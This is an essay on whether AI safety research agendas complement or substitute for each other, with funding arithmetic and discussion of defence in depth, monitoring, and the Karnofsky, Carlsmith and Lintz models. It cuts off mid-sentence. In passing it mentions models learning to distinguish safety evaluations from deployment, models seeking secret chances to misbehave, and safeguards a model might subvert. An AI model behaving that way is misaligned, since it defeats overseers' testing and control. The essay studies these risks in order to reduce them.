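# Complementarity among AI safety agendas: the case for diversification and its limits

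## Safety agendas and the dispute over spreading effort

The field of AI safety tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Researchers, companies and governments pursue several agendas, or lines of work, each with its own methods and theory of how it reduces risk. Money, computing power and experienced people are scarce, so anyone who funds or plans the work has to decide how many agendas to support and how much to give each.

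One argument for spreading effort across safety agendas is that the agendas help each other. Two agendas are complements if more work on one raises the value of adding to the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. If the agendas are complements, a funder who backs one and neglects the others also gets less out of the one they back. Whether the agendas are complements depends a good deal on what each produces and who uses it.

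### The main agendas

Alignment training teaches a model to do what its developers intend and to refuse harmful requests. Its product is the trained model, which the developer sells or uses.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn what the model represents and why it acts as it does. Most users of their tools and findings are other researchers, including those who test models before release.

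Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge how worried to be.

Deployment safeguards surround a finished model, and the companies that run the model operate them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists the common ones: filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and watermarks or provenance tags that help investigators after an incident.

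Security protects the model from theft and tampering. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run it without any filters. Developers are the main users of this work, along with governments that fear a rival state will steal the weights.

Governance produces rules and the institutions that apply them: laws, technical standards, company policies, agreements between states. Regulators, courts and company boards use them.

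These agendas overlap. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, pointed out that transparency, meaning direct human access to a trained system's goals and properties, was a core mechanism in six of eleven alignment proposals that Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. Slow progress in interpretability would have held those six back, but the other five relied on it less or not at all.

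### The dilution objection

One worry about breadth is that a funder who spreads money thinly may leave every agenda short. An agenda may pay off only after a large investment, because a team has to hire senior people, buy computing power and work through its early failures before it makes anything others can use.

Suppose a foundation has $60 million to spend on six agendas, and each agenda yields nothing usable until it has received $30 million. An equal split gives each agenda $10 million and finishes none of them, while funding only two finishes both. If the threshold were $5 million instead, an equal split would finish all six with half the money left over, and the objection to spreading funds would disappear. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the size of the threshold relative to the budget, which nobody has measured well for any agenda.

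Attention, like money, can be scarce. One commenter on Leech's post argued that alignment probably requires very focused work, and that research by people with other goals will probably not help much with some of the core problems. On that view, ten researchers who work only on alignment may contribute more than a hundred who work on it incidentally.

Proponents of complementarity respond that this objection assumes each finished agenda is valuable on its own. Two finished agendas may be worth little if both depend on a third that nobody worked on. For example, a good law and a good training method are of little use if neither the regulator nor the developer can measure whether the method worked.

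This reply is fair but limited. Suppose two agendas each have a $30 million threshold, and finishing one is worth 1 unit of safety while finishing both is worth 10. With $60 million, the funder should finish both. With $40 million, an even split finishes neither and yields zero, while putting $30 million into one yields 1. Complementarity raises the value of finishing both agendas but doesn't reduce the funding they need. It therefore answers the dilution objection only where the budget can fund both agendas to their thresholds, or where unfinished work in one is of some use to another. An interpretability tool that works half the time might meet the second condition if it can flag test results that deserve another look.

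### Three reasons to diversify

Discussions of spreading effort across safety agendas tend to conflate three reasons for doing so: uncertainty about which agenda is right, diminishing returns within an agenda, and complementarity between agendas. Each reason supports a different division of effort.

The argument from uncertainty has the longest history in the field. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, observed that safety researchers were trying to make future systems safe without knowing what those systems would look like. Research groups therefore had to make assumptions, which the post sorted along several dimensions. One was whether future systems will resemble current ones. If they will, experiments on current systems are very useful, and if not, researchers do better to derive safety properties from first principles. Other dimensions were whether people should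 write down what they want an AI to do or have it learn this from human feedback, and whether advanced AI will be one unified agent or an assembly of separately trained parts that can check each other.

Krakovna judged a research direction by whether it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. By that test, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for highly theoretical work, deserved support even though its research was controversial, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. The post raised the possibility of grantmakers filtering proposals for quality and then holding a lottery among those that passed. It closed by advising against relying on a single approach.

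That advice sounds like investment advice, and the analogy is looser than it looks. Investors accept a lower expected return in exchange for a steadier one. A funder who simply wants the lowest probability of catastrophe has no use for steadiness as such. Say that exactly one of two agendas rests on correct assumptions, with a 60% chance that it is agenda A and a 40% chance that it is agenda B. Say too that the right agenda's chance of success rises in proportion to spending and reaches certainty at $10 million. A funder with $10 million who puts everything into A succeeds with probability 60%. An even split succeeds with probability 50%. Uncertainty alone has recommended concentration. With $20 million the answer flips, because the funder can now complete both agendas and be sure of having completed the right one. Hedging pays once the likelier agenda has as much as it can use. (Early spending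 can also pay for itself by showing which assumption is wrong, though that argues for small exploratory grants more than for a permanently broad portfolio.)

The argument from diminishing returns for splitting effort does not depend on uncertainty. The first good team in an agenda takes the most promising problems, leaving less promising ones for the tenth. A curve that rises ever more slowly is called concave, and *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how to divide charitable resources, explains why such a curve favours a split. For a concave function, the value at the average of two different amounts exceeds the average of their values, or f((h₀ + h₁)/2) > (f(h₀) + f(h₁))/2. A funder with a budget of h₀ + h₁ and two causes with the same concave curve therefore does better to give each the average than to give one h₀ and the other h₁. The dilution objection assumes that the curve is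 convex, at least at the start, since each extra dollar below a threshold brings the agenda closer to the point where funding begins to have an effect.

Complementarity is about how spending on one agenda changes the value of spending on another. It is separate from what anyone knows about the agendas and from how the returns to a single agenda change as spending on it grows. *When causes multiply*, a post about setting priorities among charitable causes, contrasts causes whose effects add up, where it makes sense to fund the single best one, with causes whose effects multiply, where it makes sense to fund several.

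Any one of the three reasons can change the decision when the other two are absent. The table gives an example of each, with $20 million to spend on agendas A and B.

| What the funder faces | All $20m in A | $10m in each |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only: one agenda is right (60% A, 40% B), and $10m completes either | 60% chance of success | Certain success |
| Diminishing returns only: both work, and each adds the square root of its spending in millions | 4.5 units | 6.3 units |
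| Complementarity only: both work, and the result is A's spending in millions times B's | 0 units | 100 units |

In the uncertainty case, a funder who learned that A was right would have no reason to fund B. In the diminishing-returns case, money in A has no effect on what the next million buys in B. The complementarity case involves no uncertainty about either agenda, and returns within an agenda do not diminish. If B already has $10 million, every extra million in A adds 10 units. Splitting the money does better in this case only because each agenda multiplies the value of the other.

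The reason for diversifying matters most when a funder chooses which agenda to add next. A funder who wants to hedge looks for the agenda whose assumptions differ most from those already covered. One concerned about diminishing returns looks for the least crowded agenda. One who values complementarity looks for the work that existing agendas need in order to progress, which may be in a crowded field that shares all their assumptions. An argument for one of these choices does not support the others, but much loose talk about "a balanced portfolio" conflates them.

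Krakovna's own post contains a mild example of complementarity. The post argues throughout for spreading effort as a hedge, but it also remarks that writing rules directly, though unlikely to work by itself, can give researchers some idea of the ideal they are trying to approximate from data. If that is right, work on written rules makes work on learned goals more productive, and this would hold even if everyone agreed on which approach would win.

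### When neglect is tolerable

The plainest early statement of the third reason is a short Effective Altruism Forum post from July 2020, in which Leech asked how neglected AI safety really was. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and that some of their work bore on safety, whatever they called it. Even if this work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the problem, Leech argued, academia's contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as that of the small community that described itself as working on AI safety. Leech expressed low confidence in the specific figures.

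A commenter replied that some parts of safety might be neglected even if the field as a whole is not, and that whether this matters depends on whether the parts are substitutes or complements. The commenter gave debate and amplification as an example of substitutes. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and hands those to AI assistants. Both are ways for people to supervise a system on questions they could not judge unaided, so if one works, the field can do without the other. The example of complements was alignment and robustness. A system that has the right goals but goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs is still dangerous, and so is one that reliably pursues the wrong goals. The commenter concluded that the field probably has to solve both.

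The comment added that the same is perhaps true of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment means the trained model adopts that objective.

A commenter in the thread agreed and went further, saying that people who think about AI strategy had thought a lot about the ratio of safety work to capabilities work but little about the ratio between complementary parts of safety. The commenter also cited the researcher Ben Garfinkel's observation that reward engineering, the design of the signal that training rewards, is useful for building more capable systems as well as safer ones. On this account, much progress on reward engineering without matching progress on inner alignment could do harm, which would be worse than wasting effort.

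The exchange is a few paragraphs long and offers no evidence for its examples. Debate and amplification can replace each other only if at least one of them works. If both fail for the same reason, a funder who neglected all other forms of supervision has made a serious mistake. The second example also claims more than complementarity requires. If alignment and robustness are both necessary, either is worthless without the other, whereas complements need only make each other more valuable. Still, the exchange raised the right question about any neglected agenda, which is whether something else can serve the same purpose.

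### The claimed dependences

The case for complementarity among safety agendas rests mostly on three dependences. One is that evaluations need interpretability. A test of behaviour is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use, and Fattahi's summary *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications* (2026) lists among that report's critical findings that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real deployment. If researchers could read a model's internal state, they might detect that it had recognised the test, or suppress the recognition and see what changed. However, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay that deliberately omits hedges, argues that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. Both claims can be true, since interpretability may make tests more trustworthy without being necessary for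 alignment.

Another claim is that governance needs technical standards and measurement. A rule that requires "adequate" safeguards is hard to enforce until someone can define "adequate" and test for it. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that reviewed the 2026 report for its clients, notes that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legally required. It also notes that evidence on how well safeguards work in real conditions is limited, and that liability is hard to assign because harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices. Help Net Security raises a similar problem for corporate security chiefs, who have to judge their exposure without dependable benchmarks. A better-drafted law would not fix these gaps in measurement.

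The remaining claim concerns defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that safety can survive the failure of some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, stresses this approach. Its predecessor, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), illustrates it with a "Swiss cheese diagram", in which each slice is a safeguard and each hole is a weakness in it. A threat gets through only where the holes line up, so several flawed safeguards together can stop a threat that would get past any one of them. The safeguards belong to different agendas: training a model to refuse harmful requests, placing filters around it, and monitoring it after release. According to the update's highlights, combining safeguards from all these stages strengthens overall protection.

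The picture illustrates compensation, where one layer catches what another missed. That is a good reason to have more than one layer, but it is a weaker claim than complementarity. It may even suggest that the layers are substitutes, since a slice with no holes would make the others redundant. For layers to be complements, a better filter would have to make monitoring more useful, for instance by removing so many routine attempts that human reviewers had time to read the remaining alarms. The picture also works best when the holes fall in different places, which they may not if a trick that works on the model also works on a filter built from a copy of it.

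## What makes two safety efforts complements or substitutes

Adding a second safeguard to an AI system may make further work on the first more or less valuable, depending on how the two combine to prevent harm. Three simple arrangements cover most of what people mean when they say that safety agendas depend on each other, and the effect differs among them.

### The definition

Let S be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and let x and y be the amounts of effort that go into two agendas. The value of a little more x is ∂S/∂x. The agendas are complements where this value rises as y grows (∂²S/∂x∂y > 0) and substitutes where it falls (∂²S/∂x∂y < 0). Where the cross-partial derivative is zero, the value of extra work on one agenda doesn't depend on the effort put into the other.

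For smooth functions, complementarity runs both ways because the order of differentiation makes no difference. If more interpretability work raises the value of extra evaluation work, then more evaluation work raises the value of extra interpretability work to the same degree. This holds even when the dependence sounds one-way, as in the claim that evaluations need interpretability.

When efforts are all-or-nothing, a sum replaces the derivative: the value of doing both plus the value of doing neither, minus the value of doing each one alone. Reliability engineers apply this sum to the parts of a machine. *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) describes a positive result as synergy, since one part becomes more important when the other is working.

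Under this definition, complements may or may not be useful on their own. If x alone yields 1 unit, y alone yields 1 and both together yield 3, the two are complements, even though each is useful without the other.

### Redundant layers

Suppose a threat causes a catastrophe only if it gets past two safeguards, which fail with probabilities p1 and p2. If the failures are independent, which is often too optimistic an assumption, the probability of catastrophe is P = p1 · p2.

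With p1 = 0.2 and no second layer, halving p1 cuts the risk from 0.2 to 0.1. With a second layer at p2 = 0.2, the same improvement cuts the risk from 0.04 to 0.02, a reduction of 0.02 instead of 0.1. The second layer has therefore removed four fifths of the value of improving the first. This makes redundant layers substitutes in absolute terms, but they are neutral in relative terms because halving p1 halves P whatever the value of p2.

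The layers' failure probabilities multiply, so each layer prevents less harm as the others improve, contrary to the common claim that layers multiply each other's value. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, using "×" loosely to mean that the factors interact. On their account, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it and robustness research reduces vulnerability. If the formula is a literal product, the three agendas are substitutes in absolute terms, because halving the hazard prevents less harm once vulnerability has been halved.

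Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply the same arithmetic to extinction. A risk must get past prevention (with probability c), then past the response that would keep the damage from going global (g), then past humanity's resilience (e), so the probability of extinction is c · g · e. Cutting c by 0.1 lowers that probability by 0.1 · g · e, which is a larger reduction when the other two defences are weak. They recommend spreading a large enough budget over all three layers because returns diminish within each layer, and their argument doesn't require the layers to raise each other's value. In some cases they would skip a layer. Once a large asteroid has caused a catastrophe, little can stop the damage from going global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food production instead.

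Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing relative reductions: which of the three probabilities can a given budget halve the most times? That works for choosing between layers against a single risk. A funder deciding whether to pay for another layer, when the money has other uses, needs to know the absolute reduction in risk. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a response to their paper, looks for a scale on which equal steps would deserve equal spending, and leaves open whether this is the right question. Layers can look like neither complements nor substitutes after a change of scale, even though each still prevents the same number of catastrophes.

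Substitutes can still be worth having. A 2025 post on AI company Anthropic's alignment blog proposed about half a dozen safeguards, called "bumpers", chosen so that no model of the relevant capability could subvert all of them at once. This approach largely forgoes principled, highly confident arguments for safety. If each bumper failed independently a fifth of the time, adding the second would lower the probability that all of them fail by 0.16, and adding the sixth would lower it by about 0.0003. Even with these diminishing returns, six crude safeguards may be a better choice than one excellent safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

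### Steps that are all required

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Let d be the chance that a monitor detects an attack and r the chance that the operators respond in time. The share of attacks they avert is d · r. Raising d from 0.5 to 1 increases that share by 0.25 when r = 0.5, and by 0.5 when r = 1. Better response doubles the value of better detection in this example, so detection and response are complements.

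This formula multiplies the probabilities that each required part works, whereas the formula for redundant layers multiplies the probabilities that each layer fails. Much of the confusion about "multiplying" safeguards comes from treating these two products as the same.

Many real systems mix the two arrangements. *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems* analyses machines made of several groups of parts, where every group must work. Some groups need all their parts to work, while others need only one. Dewan and Jain found that making one part more reliable never lowers the value of making another more reliable, unless both belong to the same group and that group needs only one working part.

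The alarm example illustrates the rule if we add a second monitor. Each monitor independently catches half of all attacks, and the response team stops half of the attacks that are caught. One monitor then prevents 25% of attacks, and the second prevents a further 12.5%. If the team stopped every attack that was caught, those figures would double to 50% and 25%. The monitors are substitutes for each other because the second adds less than the first, and each complements the response team because a better team makes it more valuable. Whether monitoring is a complement therefore depends on which other effort it is paired with.

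When every step is required, there is also more to gain from improving the weakest one. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) describes a system with three necessary parts, whose reliabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96, that functions about 90% of the time. The least reliable part matters most, but only slightly, because all three are good. The difference is larger when the reliabilities are far apart. If detection works 10% of the time and response 90%, an extra percentage point of detection averts nine times as much harm as an extra point of response.

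### Pass marks

Now suppose two independent layers each fail with probability 0.1, and a rule requires that the probability of all layers failing together be at most 0.01. Either layer alone fails ten times too often, but both fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which just meets the limit. If only meeting the limit counts, neither layer has any value without the other. The threshold has turned the redundant layers from before from substitutes into complements. The complementarity ends once the limit is met, because a third layer would then add nothing.

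A law could create such a pass mark. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), thinks it reasonable to forbid companies to proceed with AI that might kill everyone until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.) Under such a rule, two layers that together pass are worth as much as permission to proceed. But a system that fails stays off, so the added layer mainly provides access to the system's benefits. If nobody enforces the pass mark and the system runs anyway, a single layer that cuts the risk from 1 to 0.1 removes nine tenths of the danger, even though it would not pass on its own.

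Repeated danger has a similar effect without any rule. Suppose civilisation faces 50 independent threats, any of which is fatal if it gets through. With a single layer at p1 = 0.2, survival is almost impossible, and halving p1 raises the chance only to about 0.5%. Adding a second layer at p2 = 0.2 makes work on the first far more valuable, because halving p1 then raises the chance of survival from 13% to 36%.

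With T such threats, two redundant layers are complements as long as the expected number of breaches, T · p1 · p2, is greater than one, and substitutes once it falls below one. Relatedly, Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines" (90% is one nine and 99.99% is four). If existential catastrophe strikes at random at a constant average rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. On that measure, redundant layers are always complements, because doubling a long expected lifetime adds more years than doubling a short one. The conclusion that they are substitutes holds for a single danger, or for a run of dangers that is already mostly under control.

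### Karnofsky's playbook

The distinction between a plan and a playbook in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) bears on which of these arrangements fits AI safety. A plan suits a situation in which failure is nearly certain by default and success requires hitting several targets, as in starting a company. A playbook is a set of plays, each of which might be useful, so people can try many of them and do more of what works. Karnofsky thinks AI risk calls for a playbook, because humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety community barely grows and discovers nothing surprising. In his view, the best interventions help a little if they succeed somewhat and a lot if they succeed greatly, even if people badly neglect the others.

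Karnofsky lists four of them, and for each asks what success would be big enough to put the world in a very good position even with the other three going poorly:

- In alignment research, it would be a technique that works on systems far beyond human ability and costs developers little to use.
- In standards and monitoring, a few companies' voluntary commitments would grow into regulation that one or more governments enforce worldwide.
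- A careful and successful AI company would gain a lead of several months and use it to have AI systems do alignment research. (Karnofsky disclosed being married to Anthropic's president.)
- In information security, Karnofsky concedes that the idea hardly applies, apart from a somewhat far-fetched case in which someone builds an environment secure enough to hold misaligned systems more capable than people.

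So by Karnofsky's own account the claim to win alone holds for three plays out of four.

Karnofsky's playbook is compatible with agendas being complements. Its claim that a play still helps when people neglect the others is about the play's value when the others are near zero, while complementarity is about how that value changes as the others grow. Karnofsky's cases of modest success contain plenty of complementarity. If interpretability researchers caught one apparently well-behaved model looking for chances to misbehave in secret, the case for standards would be much stronger. Even a voluntary standard full of loopholes could create a large financial prize for whoever finds an attractive approach to alignment. A careful company could fund both kinds of work. This resembles the formula x + y + xy, where each agenda has value alone and the two have extra value together. Karnofsky rejects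 only the bleaker formula xy, in which neither has any value without the other.

A comment by Carl Shulman, which Karnofsky quotes in the notes, suggests that standards can achieve less on their own than the playbook implies. Shulman observes that effective compute, the computing power behind AI adjusted for better algorithms, grows fourfold or more each year, so a developer who defies the rules with a sixteenth of the resources can create the same danger within one or two years. Unless regulation can block an explosion in capabilities, it only delays the danger briefly. The delay is useful because researchers might get alignment, or a way of reading AI systems' minds, to work in an extra three, six or twelve months. It is much less useful if nobody is working on those problems.

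Karnofsky also says that any and all of the plays can improve the odds. That is true only if success at one doesn't make another danger worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a tension between control and distribution. Some dangers are reasons to restrict access to the most advanced models, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread access widely. An intervention can therefore have negative value for someone who worries most about the danger it aggravates, whereas a substitute only loses some of its value. Karnofsky allows for something like this when he calls help for AI companies the play with the greatest potential downside.

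### Carlsmith's three security factors

Carlsmith offered a more structured model in 2025, in the third essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, using three "security factors". Safety progress extends the range, capability restraint steers or slows development, and risk evaluation tracks both the frontier and the range and forecasts how the next step in development would change them.

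Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight that finds it, and restraint is the ability to stay put until the way is clear.

In this model, evaluation and restraint are complements. Evaluation does little for a developer who won't stop, and a developer who can stop but can't evaluate the risk has to choose between guessing and never moving forward. Progress and restraint look more like substitutes, because both close the same gap. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes staying safe as some combination of outpacing the growth in capability and restraining it. If the frontier is about to overshoot the range by four steps, four steps of extra safety progress will close the gap, and so will four steps of restraint,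 or two of each.

But restraint also gives researchers time. In a 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith roughly estimates how much a year of delay has to reduce risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year. Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, and supposes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would end both. Another year of delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts present lives or the future of civilisation. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to achieve, at least for some years. But if no one learned anything about safety during the delay, the misalignment risk would not fall, and the year would be a net loss on this accounting.

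So the value of restraint can turn from negative to positive as safety research grows, which makes the two strong complements. This fits with Carlsmith's view, which does not accept that the safety community should all but abandon technical work and campaign for restraint.

Progress and restraint can be substitutes or complements, depending on how long the restraint lasts. If humanity never builds the dangerous systems, it doesn't need a method for making them safe, so restraint substitutes for progress. The two are complements when restraint only delays those systems, because the main purpose of the delay is to find that method. Carlsmith doubts that a halt lasting decades would hold. Someone more confident in such a halt has less reason to fund alignment research alongside the campaign for it. Economists call a payoff supermodular when every pair of inputs are complements, and Carlsmith's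 model could have that property only when restraint is temporary.

### The three pillars, and where the views differ

The most demanding of these models grew out of a very pessimistic one in Soares (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. Soares put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because technical, organisational and global conditions must all go well to avoid it. Lintz discussed the model with Soares and developed a version of it in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*. In this version, success requires some sufficient combination of three pillars: technical alignment research, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination among those who might deploy AGI.

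Lintz suggests imagining that victory requires 100 points, which humanity might earn across three pillars as 33, 33 and 34, or as 90, 5 and 5. Strength in one pillar can make up for weakness in another, but every pillar generally needs a minimum. Even a cheap and easy solution to alignment does nothing until the leading developers adopt it. Lintz also argues that success on one pillar can make another easier. A reliable way to read an AI's mind might be worth 60 points of technical progress, and would then bring 60 points on deployment decisions with little further effort, since anyone could see whether a system was aligned.

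This model therefore combines all three arrangements: a required minimum, substitution above it, and a pass mark. The pass mark reflects Lintz's background assumption that deploying unaligned AGI means doom. Taken literally, it implies that ten extra points would prevent doom in a world with 90 points but make no difference in one with 50.

Nobody knows where the mark is, however, and that matters a great deal. Suppose the required total is uncertain and follows a bell curve centred on 100, so that a world with a given number of points has these chances of success:

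| Points | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The same two agendas, scored the same way, can be complements or substitutes depending on the starting point. Say each agenda can add 20 points. In a world that starts at 60, whichever comes first raises the chance of success by 14 percentage points and the other then adds 34, so they are complements. In a world that starts at 100, the first adds 34 percentage points and the second adds 14, so they are substitutes.

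People who want a plan and people content with a playbook probably disagree largely about this starting point. Soares places the world near the left of the table, where one success alone hardly changes the odds. Karnofsky places it far enough to the right that each success helps even without the others, and he recognises that many critics want something more like a plan because they think the baseline odds are so low. Carlsmith treats the difficulty of the problem as unknown and wants to improve the odds at the margin. He warns that aiming for safety even in the worst case may be a poor use of extra resources.

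Even if Lintz and Karnofsky agreed about the odds, Lintz's model would still require at least a little of every pillar, while Karnofsky's playbook would not. Suppose researchers find an alignment technique that is easy to adopt, and most developers use it but a few reckless ones don't. Karnofsky hopes that aligned systems would then heavily outnumber misaligned ones and keep them in check. But if Lintz is right that one unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, the few reckless developers are enough to cause that outcome, so coordination is also required. Karnofsky grants that attack might be so much easier than defence that superior numbers wouldn't help, but doesn't think this is the right default guess.

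## How to divide a budget between complementary agendas

A funder who knows that two agendas are complements still needs a formula for how spending turns into safety to decide how much to give each one. The usual starting point is a formula that multiplies the two agendas' contributions.

### The multiplicative rule

Let x and y be everyone's total spending on two agendas, and suppose the result is S = A·x^α·y^β, where A stands for everything else that affects the result. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have long used to relate a country's output to its labour and capital. The exponents are output elasticities, so if x rises by 1%, S rises by about α%.

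An extra dollar for the first agenda raises S by the fraction α/x, and an extra dollar for the second raises it by β/y. If one fraction is larger, moving a dollar to that agenda increases S. The two fractions are therefore equal at the best split, which gives x/y = α/β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the first agenda should get two thirds of the money.

The blog post *Multiplicative Factors in Games and Cause Prioritization* (2015) uses a fighting game to work out the simplest case, in which both elasticities are equal. A character's strength is its health times the damage it does per second. The player has $100 to spend on swords and shields, which cost $1 each. A sword adds 5 damage per second and a shield adds 20 health. Buying 50 of each is best and gives a strength of 250 × 1,000 = 250,000, whereas 80 swords and 20 shields give 160,000. The nth dollar spent on swords multiplies damage by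 n/(n − 1) whatever a sword costs, so half the money should go to swords even if they are ten times as expensive as shields. With three such factors, each should get a third of the money.

The post argued against a claim then common among effective altruists, that one cause was so many times more important than the rest (10^30 times, say) that the others were negligible. If the value of the future is X·G, where X is the chance that humanity survives and G is how good the future is if it does, the enormous size of the future raises the value of work on both factors. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, the size of the future is part of A, which doesn't affect the best split.

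*When causes multiply* credits Sam Bankman-Fried with the equal-split case and extends it to unequal elasticities. If labour had an elasticity of 1 and capital 0.1, labour should get ten times as much money as capital. A commenter objected that a cause 44 orders of magnitude more impactful than another would still get practically all the money. That would be true if the 44 orders of magnitude were a ratio of output elasticities, but the arguments that produce such numbers are usually about stakes.

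### What a single donor should do

The α : β rule describes how all funders' combined spending should be split, so it is a poor guide to dividing one donor's gift. Suppose α and β are still 0.6 and 0.3, other funders already spend $80 million on the first agenda and $10 million on the second, and a donor has another $10 million to give.

| Where the donor's $10m goes | Rise in S |
|---|---|
| All to the first agenda | 7% |
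| Two thirds to the first, one third to the second | 14% |
| Half to each | 17% |
| All to the second agenda | 23% |

At first, a dollar does four times as much in the second agenda as in the first (0.3/10 against 0.6/80). It still does twice as much after the donor has given the second agenda the whole $10 million. Splitting the money would make sense only once the second agenda's funding had reached $40 million. So this donor can fully accept that the agendas are complementary and still give the entire sum to the second, even though it has the lower elasticity.

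*When causes multiply* anticipates part of this problem. It concedes that effective altruists can hardly change the worldwide ratio of spending between large causes, so for them the exercise will often just pick out a single cause to fund, as if the causes were additive. Carl Shulman argued in a comment that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement, yet it might raise the benefit of saving lives through a malaria charity by only a fraction of a percent, because civilisation would be slightly more likely to survive and enjoy the results. Shulman thought diminishing returns within each cause mattered much more than multiplication between causes. The author agreed, and granted that the post should perhaps have focused less on causes and more on particular interventions.

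The arithmetic supports Shulman. If the donor above gives $5 million to each agenda, the two gifts taken separately would raise S by 3.7% and 12.9%, or 16.6% in all. Together they raise it by 17.1%, so their interaction adds half a percentage point. For a gift of $100,000, also split evenly, the interaction is negligible, at about one part in three thousand of the benefit.

A small donor can ignore how the parts of their own gift interact, but the gift still interacts with other people's spending. The $80 million already in the first agenda makes a dollar in the second about three and a half times as productive as it would be if the first had only $10 million. The donor should therefore look for neglected work that complements what others have funded heavily. Another commenter on the post wondered whether this differed from the familiar advice to consider marginal impact and neglectedness.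 For a small donor it mostly doesn't, except that neglectedness matters more when the neglected work makes well-funded work more productive.

Shulman allowed an exception for narrow fields in which a few actors control the important quantities. In such fields, multiplication can matter a good deal, and work on one cause may produce knowledge or a reputation that makes work on another more efficient. A safety agenda that depends on a few grants is closer to this exception than world poverty is. A foundation that supplies half of an agenda's money can change the ratio, so the α : β rule is useful again for a funder of that size.

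### Why complementarity alone doesn't favour spreading

The conclusions so far depend on the multiplicative formula, which assumes more than complementarity. If S = (x + 2y)² instead, the cross-partial derivative is 4, which is positive, so the two agendas are complements at every level of spending. Yet a funder with a budget of 10 gets 400 by putting everything into y and only 225 by splitting it evenly.

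A unit of y always adds as much to the total as two units of x, so there is never a reason to buy x. The agendas count as complements only because the payoff rises at an increasing rate as the total grows, which means any addition makes the next one more valuable, whichever agenda each goes to.

The general theory for this case is that of supermodular payoffs, in which all inputs are complements. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, trace the study of these payoffs to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s. Take any two plans, and form a large plan from the higher amount of each input and a small plan from the lower amounts. The payoff is supermodular if the large and small plans are always together worth at least as much as the original two. For example, suppose one plan has 3 units of interpretability and 1 of evaluations, and another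 has 1 and 3. The large plan then has 3 units of each, and the small plan has 1 of each. With S = xy, the large and small plans are together worth 9 + 1 = 10, while the original two are worth 3 + 3 = 6.

The definition of complementarity does not require diminishing returns. Milgrom and Roberts note that any convex (upward-curving) function of x + y is supermodular. The function (x + 2y)², which gives y twice the weight of x, is also supermodular.

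The best-known result in the field is Topkis's monotonicity theorem. When a change makes more of one input worthwhile, the best amounts of all the other inputs rise or stay the same. Milgrom and Roberts explain that each increase raises the return to the others, which raises the return to the first again. So if interpretability became cheaper, a funder with no fixed budget would also buy more evaluations, which seems to support breadth.

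It fails for a fixed budget, however, because the theorem assumes that buying more of one input never forces the buyer to take less of another. In *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, Quah points out that the standard results don't cover even a shopper whose income grows, since taking the larger amount of each good from two affordable baskets may produce a basket the shopper can't afford. Quah proves that no input's best amount falls as the budget grows if the payoff is concave as well as supermodular. But an input's best amount can still stay at zero however large the budget gets. For example, the payoff x + 2y meets both conditions, yet if x and y have the same price, it is always best to spend the whole budget on y.

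Chambers and Echenique (2006) prove in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* that anyone who always prefers more to less when choosing from a finite set of bundles can be described as having a supermodular payoff. Complementarity in this sense therefore places almost no restriction on which bundles a person prefers. In the example above, the payoffs √(x + 2y), x + 2y and (x + 2y)² have negative, zero and positive cross-partials, but they rank every split in the same order, and all three are highest when everything goes into y. The sign of the cross-partial still matters to someone deciding how much money to raise in total, but by itself it does not determine how to divide a given sum.

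### How well one agenda can replace another

A better guide to the split is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another while the result stays the same. The constant-elasticity function lets it take any value:

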